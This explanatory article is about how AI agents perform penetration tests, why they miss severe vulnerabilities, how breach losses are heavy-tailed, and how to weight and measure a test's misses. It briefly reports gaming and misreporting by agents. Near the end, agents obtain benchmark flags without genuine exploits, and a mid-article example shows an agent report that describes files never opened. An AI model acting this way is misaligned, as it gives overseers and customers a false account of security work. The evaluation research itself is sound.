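# Autonomous AI penetration testing: which serious vulnerabilities agents miss, and why the rare findings matter most

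## What a penetration test does and how an AI agent carries one out

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a computer system. The testers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone read, change or disrupt what they should not, and demonstrate them so that the owner can fix them before a hostile attacker arrives. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, compares the test to having a doctor check your blood pressure. For decades people did this work with software tools. Since about 2023 researchers and companies have also built AI agents for it, which are language models that choose an action, run a tool, read the result and continue without a person directing each step. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 papers on such systems from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from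 the first half of 2026.

At the end of a penetration test, the customer receives a list of the vulnerabilities the tester found. The list can't include those the tester missed, and an intruder may need only one of them. This problem predates AI. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for businesses that handle payment cards, warns that even thorough testing may not find every instance of a weakness. The more specific concern with AI agents is that they may find many vulnerabilities and still miss the few that matter most.

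### Who orders a test, and what they get

Many customers order tests because a rule requires it. The payment-card guidance calls for a test at least once a year and after any significant change. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells public services to bring in an outside tester before they launch a public trial or handle real user data. Under the NCSC's CHECK scheme, approved companies test government departments, public bodies and critical national infrastructure.

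Before the test, customer and tester agree its scope. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the scope covers the system, the threats to consider, the technologies involved and the types of test. They also agree on rules of engagement, which set the permitted hours, how far the tester may exploit a weakness, and when the test counts as complete. Testers usually have only days or weeks, according to the card council, while a real attacker has no such deadline. For the largest exercises, in which testers imitate a targeted attack on a whole financial institution, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active phase. Conventional tests, according to the regulation, often examine a single system in isolation.

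The tester's starting knowledge also varies. In black-box testing the customer provides no inside information. In grey-box testing it provides some, such as a network diagram or a few user accounts, and in white-box testing it provides full information, including source code. The card council sees little value for its own purposes in black-box testing, which sounds the most realistic, because the tester spends time and money rediscovering what the customer could have explained. Even the European exercises, which are covert, allow "leg-ups", in which the customer gives stuck testers information or access so they can attempt the next stage.

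The report lists findings, which are the vulnerabilities a tester reports, whether or not they prove real. Each finding has a severity grade for how much harm the vulnerability allows. NCSC requires high, medium, low or informational; many commercial testers add critical at the top. Testers often start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that yields a number from 0 to 10. Under the CHECK rules, they must then adjust for the customer's situation, since the same flaw does more harm on a server full of medical records than on one that holds a canteen menu. AppSec Labs' *Sample Web Application Penetration Test Report* (2026) is a fairly typical example. Its contents page lists sections on scope and the coverage achieved, several critical findings, and an attack chain (a sequence of steps, each relying on the one before) that leads from an anonymous visitor to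 other customers' data.

### The stages of a test

Testers divide the work in slightly different ways, but the order is much the same everywhere.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The tester learns what the target consists of: its machines, websites, technologies and, in broader tests, its staff.
2. **Enumeration.** The tester lists every way in. On a network these are open ports and the services behind them; on a web application, every page and address that accepts a request.
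3. **Exploitation.** The tester picks a suspected weakness and tries to use it, which shows whether it is real.
4. **Moving further in.** From the first foothold the tester tries to gain higher privileges, reach other machines or get at sensitive data. Professionals call this post-exploitation.
5. **Reporting.** The tester writes down what happened, how serious it is and how to fix it.

In practice the sequence repeats. A foothold on one machine reveals new machines, and reconnaissance starts again from there. The most harmful results tend to come from these later rounds, when time is running low.

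### Scanner, agent, professional

A vulnerability scanner compares a system with a catalogue of known patterns. The open-source web scanner ZAP has a numbered list of alerts, most with a preset risk grade, such as low for a cookie without a certain protective setting and medium for a code library with known flaws. A scan takes seconds or minutes per machine. Scanners are good at finding what the catalogue covers, and the UK government guidance recommends automating as much of this basic testing as possible. But neither NCSC nor the card council accepts scanner output without a tester's interpretation as a penetration test.

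An agent differs from a scanner in that earlier results change what it does next. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, turn this into a measurement:

α = I(P; O) / H(P)

Here P is the system's plan, meaning the sequence of actions it performs, and O is what it observes. H(P) measures how much the plan varies from run to run, and I(P; O) measures how much of that variation the observations account for. A product that always runs the same three tools in the same order has no variation in its plan and scores 0 by convention, even if a language model writes its report. A system that shuffled its steps at random would also score 0, because its observations would explain none of the variation. A system whose every step follows from what it has seen scores 1. A buyer could estimate α from logs by comparing repeated runs on one target with runs on different targets.

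A human professional also plans, reacts and uses scanners. In 2015 the card council called penetration testing "essentially a manual endeavor" because choosing tools and spotting unusual routes of attack took judgement. Agents now do part of that work, but the professional's role still brings advantages. Under the CHECK rules, a qualified team leader decides what to test after the customer's risk owners explain their concerns in a meeting, and a named leader is accountable for the result. An agent has this information about the customer's concerns only if someone includes it in the instructions.

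Many products fall between these types, and the word "autonomous" in a brochure could refer to almost any of them. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ranks systems by whether software does the planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing. It places PentestGPT, an early adviser based on a language model, among those that only plan; a person had to type the commands and paste back the results. *APTS*, a draft standard from the software security foundation OWASP, has four levels of autonomy, from "assisted" to "autonomous".

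### One run, from first scan to report

For example, a small theatre that sells tickets online might order a grey-box test of its website. It could supply two ordinary customer accounts, exclude the payment company's servers, and allow eight hours for the test.

The model at the centre of the agent can only read and write text. The software around it, called the harness, provides its tools, memory, sub-agents and stopping rules. The harness passes the theatre's instructions to the model, which outputs a request to scan the site. The harness checks that the address is in scope, runs the scan and returns the results as text. The results show a search box, a login page and an account area where customers keep their receipts, and the model then writes a to-do list.

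A supervisor then assigns the tasks on the list to sub-agents. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes ARTEMIS, a real system that works this way. ARTEMIS writes a long, nested to-do list before the supervisor starts. The supervisor launches sub-agents, reads their logs, sends them follow-up messages and shuts them down, while a separate module writes instructions suited to each task. In the theatre's case, one sub-agent tests the search box, another the login page and a third the account area.

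The third sub-agent buys a ticket with the first account and sees that the receipt has its own web address. It then logs in with the second account, requests that address and gets the first account's receipt. A scanner might well have missed this, since the page loaded normally and contained no suspicious pattern. The sub-agent records the address, the two accounts and the server's response, then sends the supervisor a short summary.

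The summary matters because a model can hold only so much text at once. Noumi and colleagues give the example of a model that can hold 200,000 tokens (word fragments), 12,000 of which are taken up by standing instructions. If each phase of a test adds 28,000 tokens of raw output, the earliest evidence starts to drop out during the seventh phase. If each phase is instead summarized in 1,500 tokens, 125 phases fit. These figures are calculated, not measured, and some models can now hold more text, but summaries are still useful for those models because a bigger target also produces more raw output.

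A fresh sub-agent then checks the claim about the receipts by repeating the request. It also tries the request without logging in, and the site refuses, which confirms that receipts are meant to be private. The supervisor looks for a way to use the receipts in a more serious attack, finds none, and rates the finding high severity because receipts contain names and home addresses. The run ends when the to-do list is empty or the eight hours are up. Here the time runs out, and the harness has the model write the report from the stored summaries.

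### Counting what the run found and missed

Since the theatre is invented, its vulnerabilities can be too. Suppose the site has exactly ten.

| No. | Vulnerability | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error pages reveal the software version | Low | Reported |
| 2 | Login cookie lacks a protective setting | Low | Reported |
| 3 | Outdated code library has a published flaw | Medium | Reported |
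| 4 | Login page allows unlimited password guesses | Medium | Reported |
| 5 | Search box passes typed text to the database as commands | High | Reported |
| 6 | One customer can open another's receipt | High | Reported |
| 7 | Old staff page, linked from nowhere, opens without a login | High | Missed: never reached |
| 8 | A customer can claim the same refund twice | High | Missed: reached, not recognised |
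| 9 | Password reset can hand over someone else's account | Critical | Missed: recognised, not confirmed |
| 10 | Upload form accepts files it should refuse | Medium | Missed: confirmed, dropped from the report |

The report also contains two false alarms (false positives), which are reported vulnerabilities that are not real. One is a "leaked password" that is only sample text on a help page, and the other is a server flaw that the hosting company had already repaired. The run has four misses (false negatives), which are real vulnerabilities within the scope of the test that the tester did not report.

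Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tester reported, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Improving one can worsen the other. If the agent had reported only the first two rows, its precision would have been 100% but its recall only 20%. Recall also gives the cookie vulnerability in row 2 the same weight as the account takeover in row 9. Severity-weighted recall corrects this by weighting each vulnerability in proportion to the harm it allows.

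The theatre can calculate precision by checking the eight findings, but it can't calculate recall, because nobody knows every vulnerability on a live site. Measuring recall requires a target with a ground truth, a list of the vulnerabilities known to exist in it. Disclosure rules reflect this difference. OWASP's *APTS requirements* include disclosure of the false alarm rate and the test's coverage at the lowest compliance tier, but add the miss rate and the method behind it only at the second. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and vendors may assess themselves.

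### Four ways to miss a vulnerability

The agent never reached the staff page in row 7 because no link led there and it did not guess the address within the eight hours. Missing accounts can also keep testers from reaching parts of an application, which is why NCSC requires testers of web applications to repeat their work in different user roles. A narrow method can leave weaknesses unfound too. Noumi and colleagues point out that a system that only reads source code, for example, will find a weakness visible only in the running application by accident at best, however good its tools are.

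The double refund in row 8 is a different kind of failure. The agent requested a refund twice for the same ticket, and its log showed both confirmations. To recognise the problem, it had to know the theatre's rule that a ticket can be refunded only once. This is usually called a business-logic flaw, in which a normal operation breaks a rule specific to the application.

The agent did suspect a flaw in the password reset in row 9, but the test accounts had no working mailbox, so the checking step could not reproduce the problem and discarded the finding. NCSC asks testers to confirm a vulnerability "whenever possible", which allows them to report an unconfirmed one as a suspicion. Noumi and colleagues describe a similar mistake in attacks on AI models, where a test system records a failed attack when it could not evaluate the answer. This error most affects the most evasive and most severe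 responses.

The upload form finding in row 10 passed its check and then disappeared. This can happen when software merges findings that look alike, or when the model writing the report no longer has the evidence. Noumi and colleagues saw the second problem in one of their runs. By its final section, the report contradicted evidence from three phases earlier and described files the agent had never opened, although nothing had crashed and no error had appeared.

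A vulnerability gets into the report only if it passes all four points, so recall is a product of four shares. The theatre's agent reached 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities, recognised 8 of those 9, confirmed 7 of those 8 and reported 6 of those 7:

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 6/10

Improving the agent at one point in the test does not recover vulnerabilities lost at another. More hours might have uncovered the staff page but would not have helped with the upload form. If a missed vulnerability is discovered later, the agent's logs usually show whether the agent never requested the page, requested it but noted nothing, suspected the vulnerability but didn't confirm it, or confirmed it but left it out of the report. A customer who wants to trace misses this way should ask for the logs along with the report.

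## Why a few findings carry most of the value of a test

The theatre's agent reported six of the site's ten vulnerabilities but missed the only critical one, the password reset flaw. How good the test was depends on how much more damage that flaw could do than the others. If it could do three times as much as a typical flaw on the list, the report still covers a good part of the danger. If it could do a thousand times as much, the six findings hardly matter. Records of real breaches, in which someone gains unauthorized access to data or systems, are closer to the second case, although they measure damage per incident rather than per vulnerability.

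### Thin and heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Wealth is distributed this way. If a billionaire joins a group of a thousand adults, that one person probably owns most of what the group owns. Adult height, by contrast, has a thin tail. The tallest of a thousand adults might be two metres, less than a fifth above the average, and accounts for about 0.1% of the group's combined height. Mathematically, a tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows.

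One common form is the power law:

Pr(X ≥ V) = (u / V)^b, for V ≥ u

X is the size of an event, u is the size above which the formula holds, and b sets how quickly larger events become rare. A smaller b means a heavier tail. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) fitted this formula to 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal records. For incidents involving more than roughly 70,000 records, they estimated b at 0.7, give or take 0.1.

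With b = 0.7, raising the size threshold tenfold cuts the number of breaches to about a fifth, because 10^−0.7 is 0.2. Of 100 breaches with at least 70,000 records, about 20 reach 700,000, four reach 7 million and perhaps one reaches 70 million. Each step up has a fifth as many breaches, but they are ten times as large, so together they hold about twice as many records as those one step below. The few largest breaches therefore hold most of the records. For any b below 1 the formula has no finite average, and in practice the average of a growing sample jumps whenever a very large breach is added. The expected size of the largest breach is about (1 − b)/b, or 0.43, times the sum of all the others, which makes it about 30% of the total.

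### What the loss data support

Later work also found a heavy tail but disagreed about its shape. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) merged two databases and studied breaches from 2007 to April 2015. The 619 breaches above 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but held about 99% of the records counted. Almost 40% of events had no recorded size, so the 10% figure is less certain than the 99% figure. The tail grew heavier over the period, with its exponent falling from 0.57 to 0.37, but the researchers also detected a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, which makes the average finite again.

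Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found in *Hype and heavy tails* that a less extreme distribution also fits breach sizes. They took 2,253 publicly reported US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and tried more than 20 distributions on the whole range of sizes. Only the log-normal passed their statistical test. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, so very large breaches are rarer than under a power law and the average is finite. The median was 383 records for accidental breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones. Maillart and Sornette had fitted only the largest breaches, where, as Edwards and colleagues note, a log-normal and a power law are hard to tell apart. The log-normal fit is also inexact above a million records.

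This dispute changes little for someone buying a test, because the same findings are worth worrying about under either curve. The fitted values for malicious breaches give an average of about 680,000 records, more than 200 times the median, and the largest 1% of breaches would hold roughly 83% of all records. An insurer who must set aside money for the worst year in a century does need to know which curve is right.

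Records are not money, and the cost of a breach grows more slowly than its size. One cost model that Edwards and colleagues used implies that ten times as many records cost about 5.7 times as much. Losses in dollars should therefore be somewhat less lopsided than losses in records. They are still very lopsided:

| Source | Incidents | Middle of the range | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) | Publicly reported losses, 2015–2024 | Median $603,000 | Top 5% above $32 million; average $14 million |
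| Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) | About 38,000 paid US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000 | Top 10% above $920,000; top 2.5% above $5 million |

The medians differ by a factor of seven, probably because small incidents reach an insurer more often than they reach the news. Both datasets understate the worst cases, because public records leave out many indirect costs and insurance claims are capped at the policy limit. Out of 1,000 claims in the insurance data, the 25 largest cost more than $5 million each, or at least $125 million together. The 500 smallest cost at most $83,000 each, or $41.5 million together. The most expensive 2.5% of claims therefore cost at least three times as much as the cheapest half combined, and probably much more.

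An average doesn't show how unevenly losses are distributed. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 60 times the median insurance claim. The two figures come from different samples, so they don't contradict each other, but a firm that planned around only one of them would misjudge its risk.

Size explains some of the spread in losses between organisations, but most of it remains among firms of similar size. This weakens a more serious objection to using these data for a single test, which is that the tail may exist because organisations differ, and the flaws inside one organisation could be fairly equal. In Verizon's data, the median claim was $38,000 among small firms, with revenue below $25 million, and $283,000 among large enterprises. But the top 2.5% of claims started at about $1 million among the small firms, some 26 times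 the median, and at more than $22 million among the large ones, or 78 times the median. The length of the tail also depends on the type of incident and changes over time. The Cyentia Institute found that the top 10% of losses from system intrusions, the incidents closest to what a penetration test imitates, began at $221 million in 2008 and at only $7.4 million in 2024, while the corresponding figure for ransomware rose to $27.6 million.

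Edwards and colleagues argue, however, that because small breaches are almost certain to happen, policymakers might do better to reduce those than to focus on the rare ones that make headlines. That can be sensible for a government, which sees hundreds of breaches a year, but the theatre has only one customer database and can't average its losses over hundreds of others.

### Few vulnerabilities are ever exploited

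Most vulnerabilities never lead to a breach, which concentrates the harm further. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* compared 237,687 CVEs, the numbered public entries for known flaws in published software and devices, with attacks observed by a worldwide network of contributors. About 6% had ever shown signs of exploitation. Half of those turned up in no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one organisation in ten. This means that under 0.3% of published vulnerabilities (5% of 6%) ever became a widespread problem.

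Stricter counts give smaller shares. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have demonstrably used. CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* showed 1,713 entries in 2026, about 0.5% of the 318,000 CVEs published so far. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, an earlier comparison of several such catalogues, found 2,919 distinct vulnerabilities across them when CISA's list had 1,662, so no single list is complete. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from 2.7% in late 2023. The ratio fell because publication grew much faster than exploitation, and some of the newest flaws will surely join the list later.

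Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. This evidence is weak because there are few cases and little time has passed, but it doesn't suggest that AI finds only harmless flaws or that the flaws it finds are unusually dangerous.

A severity grade alone is a poor guide to which few vulnerabilities attackers will use. An organisation that fixed every CVE with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would have to act on over half of all CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company helps produce the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use each vulnerability. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1, the June 2026 version reached 0.633, up from 0.514. In the earlier Cyentia study, choosing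 what to fix by EPSS covered 93% of exploited vulnerabilities, while the same amount of repair work on those with CVSS scores of 9 or more covered 37%.

These shares do not carry over directly to a penetration test. A tester who has opened another customer's receipt has already shown that the flaw is usable, so no forecast is needed. The theatre's double refund will never have a CVE because it exists only in the theatre's own code. EPSS can help with row 3 of the theatre's list, the outdated code library, but not with rows 6 to 9.

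### Severe does not mean hard to find

Harm and difficulty can each have a heavy tail, with a few flaws causing most of the loss and a few taking far more time or skill to find than the rest. The most harmful flaws are not necessarily the hardest to find. If they were, the value of a test would depend almost entirely on exceptional skill, and an agent that did routine work thoroughly would be of little use. If the two groups are largely different, patiently checking every account and forgotten server could prevent a lot of the harm.

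The best evidence comes from the most expensive incidents. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 extreme losses from 2015 to 2019. Attacks on credentials, such as stealing or guessing passwords, appeared in 46 of them, which totaled $10 billion. Known vulnerabilities that already had a fix appeared in 22, which totaled about $8 billion. These categories may overlap because a single incident can involve several methods. One malware campaign, NotPetya, accounted for nearly 20% of all losses in the study. Neither attacking credentials nor exploiting known vulnerabilities depends on discovering a new kind of flaw.

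More recent data are consistent with this. Stolen or misused accounts were the most common way in throughout the past decade, used in 43% to 60% of the incidents for which the Cyentia Institute could identify a method. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that many of the incidents it investigates still begin with a known weakness that nobody had dealt with. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), based on the cyber insurer Resilience's own claims, lists known vulnerabilities as the largest technical cause of loss, although they made up only 7.0% of losses, down from 25% in late 2024.

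The damage also depends heavily on what the flaw gives access to. Maillart and Sornette inferred from their size distributions that once an attacker is inside an organisation, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. They used a model and did not measure anyone's effort, but the inference agrees with how databases work. The flaw in the theatre's search box could expose ten names or ten thousand, depending mainly on how many the theatre keeps.

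Under CVSS, other things being equal, a flaw gets a lower score if exploiting it requires special conditions or an existing account. The formula therefore tends to give its highest scores to flaws that are easy to exploit, but these can still be hard to find. For example, anyone who has the address can open the theatre's old staff page, but the agent never found it.

Two arguments support a closer link between severity and difficulty. First, attackers choose the easiest route that works, so breach records are full of easy routes regardless of what other flaws exist. These records are evidence that many severe flaws are easy to find, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all severe flaws that is. Second, repeated testing removes the easy flaws first. The severe flaws left on a bank's website that professionals have examined every year for a decade are likely to be difficult to find,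 while a site nobody has tested, like the theatre's, may have an obvious one. None of these datasets records both the harm a flaw caused and the work it took to find it, so how closely the two are related remains unknown.

Some of the largest losses also come through routes that a test excludes. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The theatre put its payment company's servers out of scope, perhaps because it had no right to let anyone attack them. If an intruder gets in through those servers, the tester has not missed anything by the usual definition, but the theatre loses just as much as it would if the servers had been in scope.

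### One missed route can be enough

The owner of a system has to close every serious route into it, while an attacker needs only one. Security people often call this the attacker's asymmetry. Suppose ten separate flaws each lead to the same customer database, and a tester has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. This leaves a 65% chance that at least one route stays open, even though the tester finds 90% of the flaws on average.

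How much the remaining route matters depends on the attacker. If casual attackers have a 5% chance per year of finding any given route, the chance that they find at least one of ten open routes is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Closing nine routes lowers that chance to 5%, so the test has removed most of the risk. If a determined attacker has a 90% chance of finding each route, entry is practically certain with ten routes open and still 90% likely with one, so the same nine repairs have barely reduced the risk.

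The routes are rarely independent. A tester who skips one old server misses every flaw on it, and a clever attacker and a clever agent may well look in the same places. The calculation still shows why adding up findings can mislead. If two flaws expose the same customer database, the second doesn't double the harm, and fixing only one may not protect the database at all.

Getting in is usually only the start of an attack, however, and after that the asymmetry can favor the defender. The intruder may have to find the right machine, gain higher privileges and copy the data out without setting off an alarm. If each of five steps independently has a 20% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Requiring a second login for the database, or separating the ticket office's network from the accounts department's, adds more steps. Resilience tells its customers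 that prevention will sometimes fail and that the outcome then depends on how fast they detect and contain the attack.

These defences also have gaps. An alert at three in the morning is little use to a theatre with no one on call, and an intruder with a valid password looks much like a customer. Some flaws need no second step, such as the double refund, which lets whoever discovers it collect the money.

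### How the choice of weights decides the verdict

Severity-weighted recall puts these differences in harm into the score. Each real vulnerability i receives a weight w_i, and the measure is

weighted recall = (sum of w_i over the reported vulnerabilities) / (sum of w_i over all real vulnerabilities)

Suppose a system has 1 critical, 2 high, 7 medium and 10 low vulnerabilities, and Tester A reports every medium and low one but no others. By count, A's recall is 17/20, or 85%. With weights of 8, 5, 3 and 2 from critical down to low, the total weight is 8 + 10 + 21 + 20 = 59, of which A found 41, or 69%. With weights of 1000, 100, 10 and 1, the total is 1000 + 200 + 70 + 10 = 1280, of which A found 80, or 6%.

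Tester B reports only the three worst. Bug bounty prices can provide another set of weights for comparing the testers. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's software code, has published fixed rates for its public programme from July 2026. It pays $250 for a low-severity finding, $2,000 for medium, $5,000 for high and $10,000 for critical, a ratio of 1 to 8 to 20 to 40.

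| Weights (critical, high, medium, low) | Tester A: all medium and low | Tester B: critical and high only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 8, 5, 3, 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 40, 20, 8, 1 (GitHub's bounties) | 45% | 55% |
| 1000, 100, 10, 1 | 6% | 94% |

A is far better in the first row and far worse in the last, although neither report has changed. The weights decide the result, so a weighted score published without them is incomplete. CVSS scores make poor weights because they stop at 10. A critical flaw can therefore count only a few times as much as a low one, while actual losses range from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

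Bounties are useful weights because they are real payments, but they reflect more than harm. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical finding had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more before the change. GitHub cut that by about half because it had a growing queue of reports and wanted fewer poor ones, though the harm from a critical flaw had not changed. The company also uses a second, much flatter scale. One critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low can qualify a researcher for its invitation-only programme, where a critical finding pays at least $30,000. If those thresholds are used as weights, a critical flaw is worth only seven low ones and tester A gets 61%. For the wider market, HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments over a year.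 That is about $970 per report, but an average doesn't show how much of the money went to the most severe findings.

An organisation can do better by deriving weights from its own expected losses:

w = p × L

Here p is the chance that someone uses the flaw to cause harm before the organisation would otherwise notice and repair it, and L is the loss if that happens. Good detection lowers one or both. A mid-sized company might estimate that a typical critical flaw has a 5% chance of costing it $600,000 over the next year, which gives a weight of $30,000. It might estimate a 5% chance of losing $80,000 for a high-severity flaw (a weight of $4,000), a 2% chance of losing $20,000 for a medium one ($400), and a 1% chance of losing $3,000 for a low one ($30). The 20 flaws in the example then have a total expected loss of $41,100, and tester A's findings account for $3,100 of it, about 8%.

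The inputs are guesses, but the company can debate them in terms its managers understand. Because losses have a heavy tail, it should estimate the loss L for a bad outcome as well as a typical one. Small firms can use Verizon's figures as a rough benchmark: the worst 2.5% of their claims exceeded 7% of annual revenue. EPSS can help estimate the probability p for published flaws, and the tester's own demonstration can help for the rest. If two flaws lead to the same data, the company should count the loss once and give the tester full credit only if the report includes both.

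It is best to fix the weights before the test, because afterwards each side can pick the scale that favors it. A report on a tester's performance should also give the raw counts for each severity grade, so that a hospital and a games studio can apply different weights to the same results. The choice of scale doesn't matter if one tester comes out ahead under every plausible one, but if the order changes, as it does between A and B, the buyer has to decide which losses it cares about.

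Steep weights can also make a score depend heavily on one discovery and one person's judgement of severity. Under the 1000-to-1 scale, A's score would rise from 6% to 84% if it found the one critical flaw, and to 21% if it still missed the flaw but a reviewer regraded it from critical to high. A single test with a handful of severe flaws therefore gives only a rough idea of how the same tester would do on the next system.

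## How to measure what a test missed

The scores for testers A and B depended on a complete list of the system's vulnerabilities. A customer with a live website has no such list and must estimate what a test missed from other evidence. From weakest to strongest, the options are practitioners' experience, flags captured in practice targets, the overlap between two independent testers' findings, and results on a target whose vulnerabilities are already known. Even this last kind of evidence can make an agent look better than it is.

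### Asking practitioners

Cobalt sells penetration tests performed by a community of about 500 human testers. Its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, found that 78% of security teams have experienced false negatives from automated tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* adds that the share of organisations relying entirely on automation fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that 47% now prefer a hybrid of people and software.

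These accounts differ on what question the respondents answered. Cobalt's summary refers to "automated tools" and doesn't specify a severity. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) reports that teams have seen automated scanners miss critical vulnerabilities, while Infosecurity Magazine refers to scanning tools in one sentence and AI automation in another. The difference matters because a scanner's misses are poor evidence about agents. The fall to 9% is also ambiguous, because Cobalt presents full automation as an approach that teams prefer, while Infosecurity Magazine presents it as what organisations do.

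Even with a clear question, 78% would be the share of teams that have ever seen a miss, not a miss rate. A team that runs more tests has more chances to see one. If a tool misses a critical flaw in 5% of tests, the chance of at least one miss in 30 tests is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. For a tool that misses one in 40% of tests, the chance reaches 78% after only three tests (1 − 0.6^3). The survey result could come from either tool. It also leaves out undiscovered misses, since a team learns of a miss only when a later tester, a bounty hunter or an intruder finds the flaw.

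The companies behind these surveys sell penetration testing, and Cobalt gains when buyers doubt full automation. About a month after its survey made the news, Cobalt launched a product in which human testers direct an AI engine, according to Help Net Security's *Cobalt adds Autonomous Pentest to scale application security testing* (2026). Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* (2026), based on a research firm's survey of 198 testers from Cobalt's own community, favours the kind of continuous testing service that Cobalt sells. Its rival Synack, which sells agents backed by human testers, commissioned a survey of 200 US security leaders. According to Synack's *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026), 87% of leaders trust agentic AI and 64% of organisations want agents to lead the work while people oversee it. In each company's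 survey, the most popular arrangement closely resembles the company's own product. Respondents may still have answered honestly, but buyers should ask to see the survey questions.

Testers' attitudes also reflect several different beliefs. In a later Cobalt survey, reported in IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI*, 98% of testers used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it chain a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. Some of those who weren't comfortable may think an agent would fail, while others may think it would succeed but take down a customer's server in the process.

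For *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing software, surveyed 158 practitioners in June 2026, all of whom already used AI-assisted tools. Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 88% said that at least 5% of the findings needed significant manual checking. False alarms or invented findings were the most common answer to an open question about their biggest frustration, appearing in 51 of 156 responses. One respondent had spent two days sorting 300 findings, of which 250 were junk.

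This does not show that false alarms are the bigger problem. Practitioners can count the false alarms that used up their afternoons, but they can only guess at the misses, since a miss creates no work until something goes wrong.

The respondents' answers are a good guide to which flaws a measurement should include. Across three open questions, they named business logic most often as the limitation of AI tools, well ahead of attack chaining and creativity. One gave the example of a discount coupon that should work only once per customer, which is similar to the theatre's double refund. But only 37% used AI for exploitation and attack chains, and 25% for post-exploitation, so many were judging work they had rarely let an agent try. Their answers are therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many of those flaws an agent would miss.

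### Counting captured flags

Researchers often test agents on practice targets that contain a flag, a secret string whose capture counts as success. Scoring needs no expert judgement because the string is either right or wrong. But a target with one flag allows only one success, however many vulnerabilities it has.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a score based on capturing a flag can hide. For the paper, security researchers listed the vulnerabilities that a human tester's report should contain for xben-090, a challenge that the security company XBOW had published with a single flag. They listed 20. An agent that used one of them to capture the flag would score 100%, although its recall might be only 5%, while an agent that reported 19 but never captured the flag would score zero.

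An agent can capture a flag without exploiting anything. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Their software reads the log of each attempt, assigns every step to a stage of a penetration test, and looks for the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. An attempt counts as a genuine solve if the target revealed the flag after an exploit. If the flag appeared in the target's output with no exploit before it, the agent may have just read a file that the challenge's builder left exposed. A flag can also come from a published solution or appear first in the model's own reasoning.

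The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The researchers found a genuine exploit in the logs for 62% to 87% of them, depending on the benchmark. When they counted only attacks the agent had visibly carried out, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The ranking of the models also changed. Across all four benchmarks, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. On the Hack The Box challenges it was −0.06, so a buyer who had picked a model by its flag count there would have done no better than choosing at random.

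Some of the answers that lost credit took real skill. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and decided that the model had worked out 115 and recalled only 9 from its training. However, solving a cryptography puzzle is not evidence that an agent can break into a website. The sorting also contains errors. Two language models did most of it, and security researchers who rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had appeared without a visible exploit.

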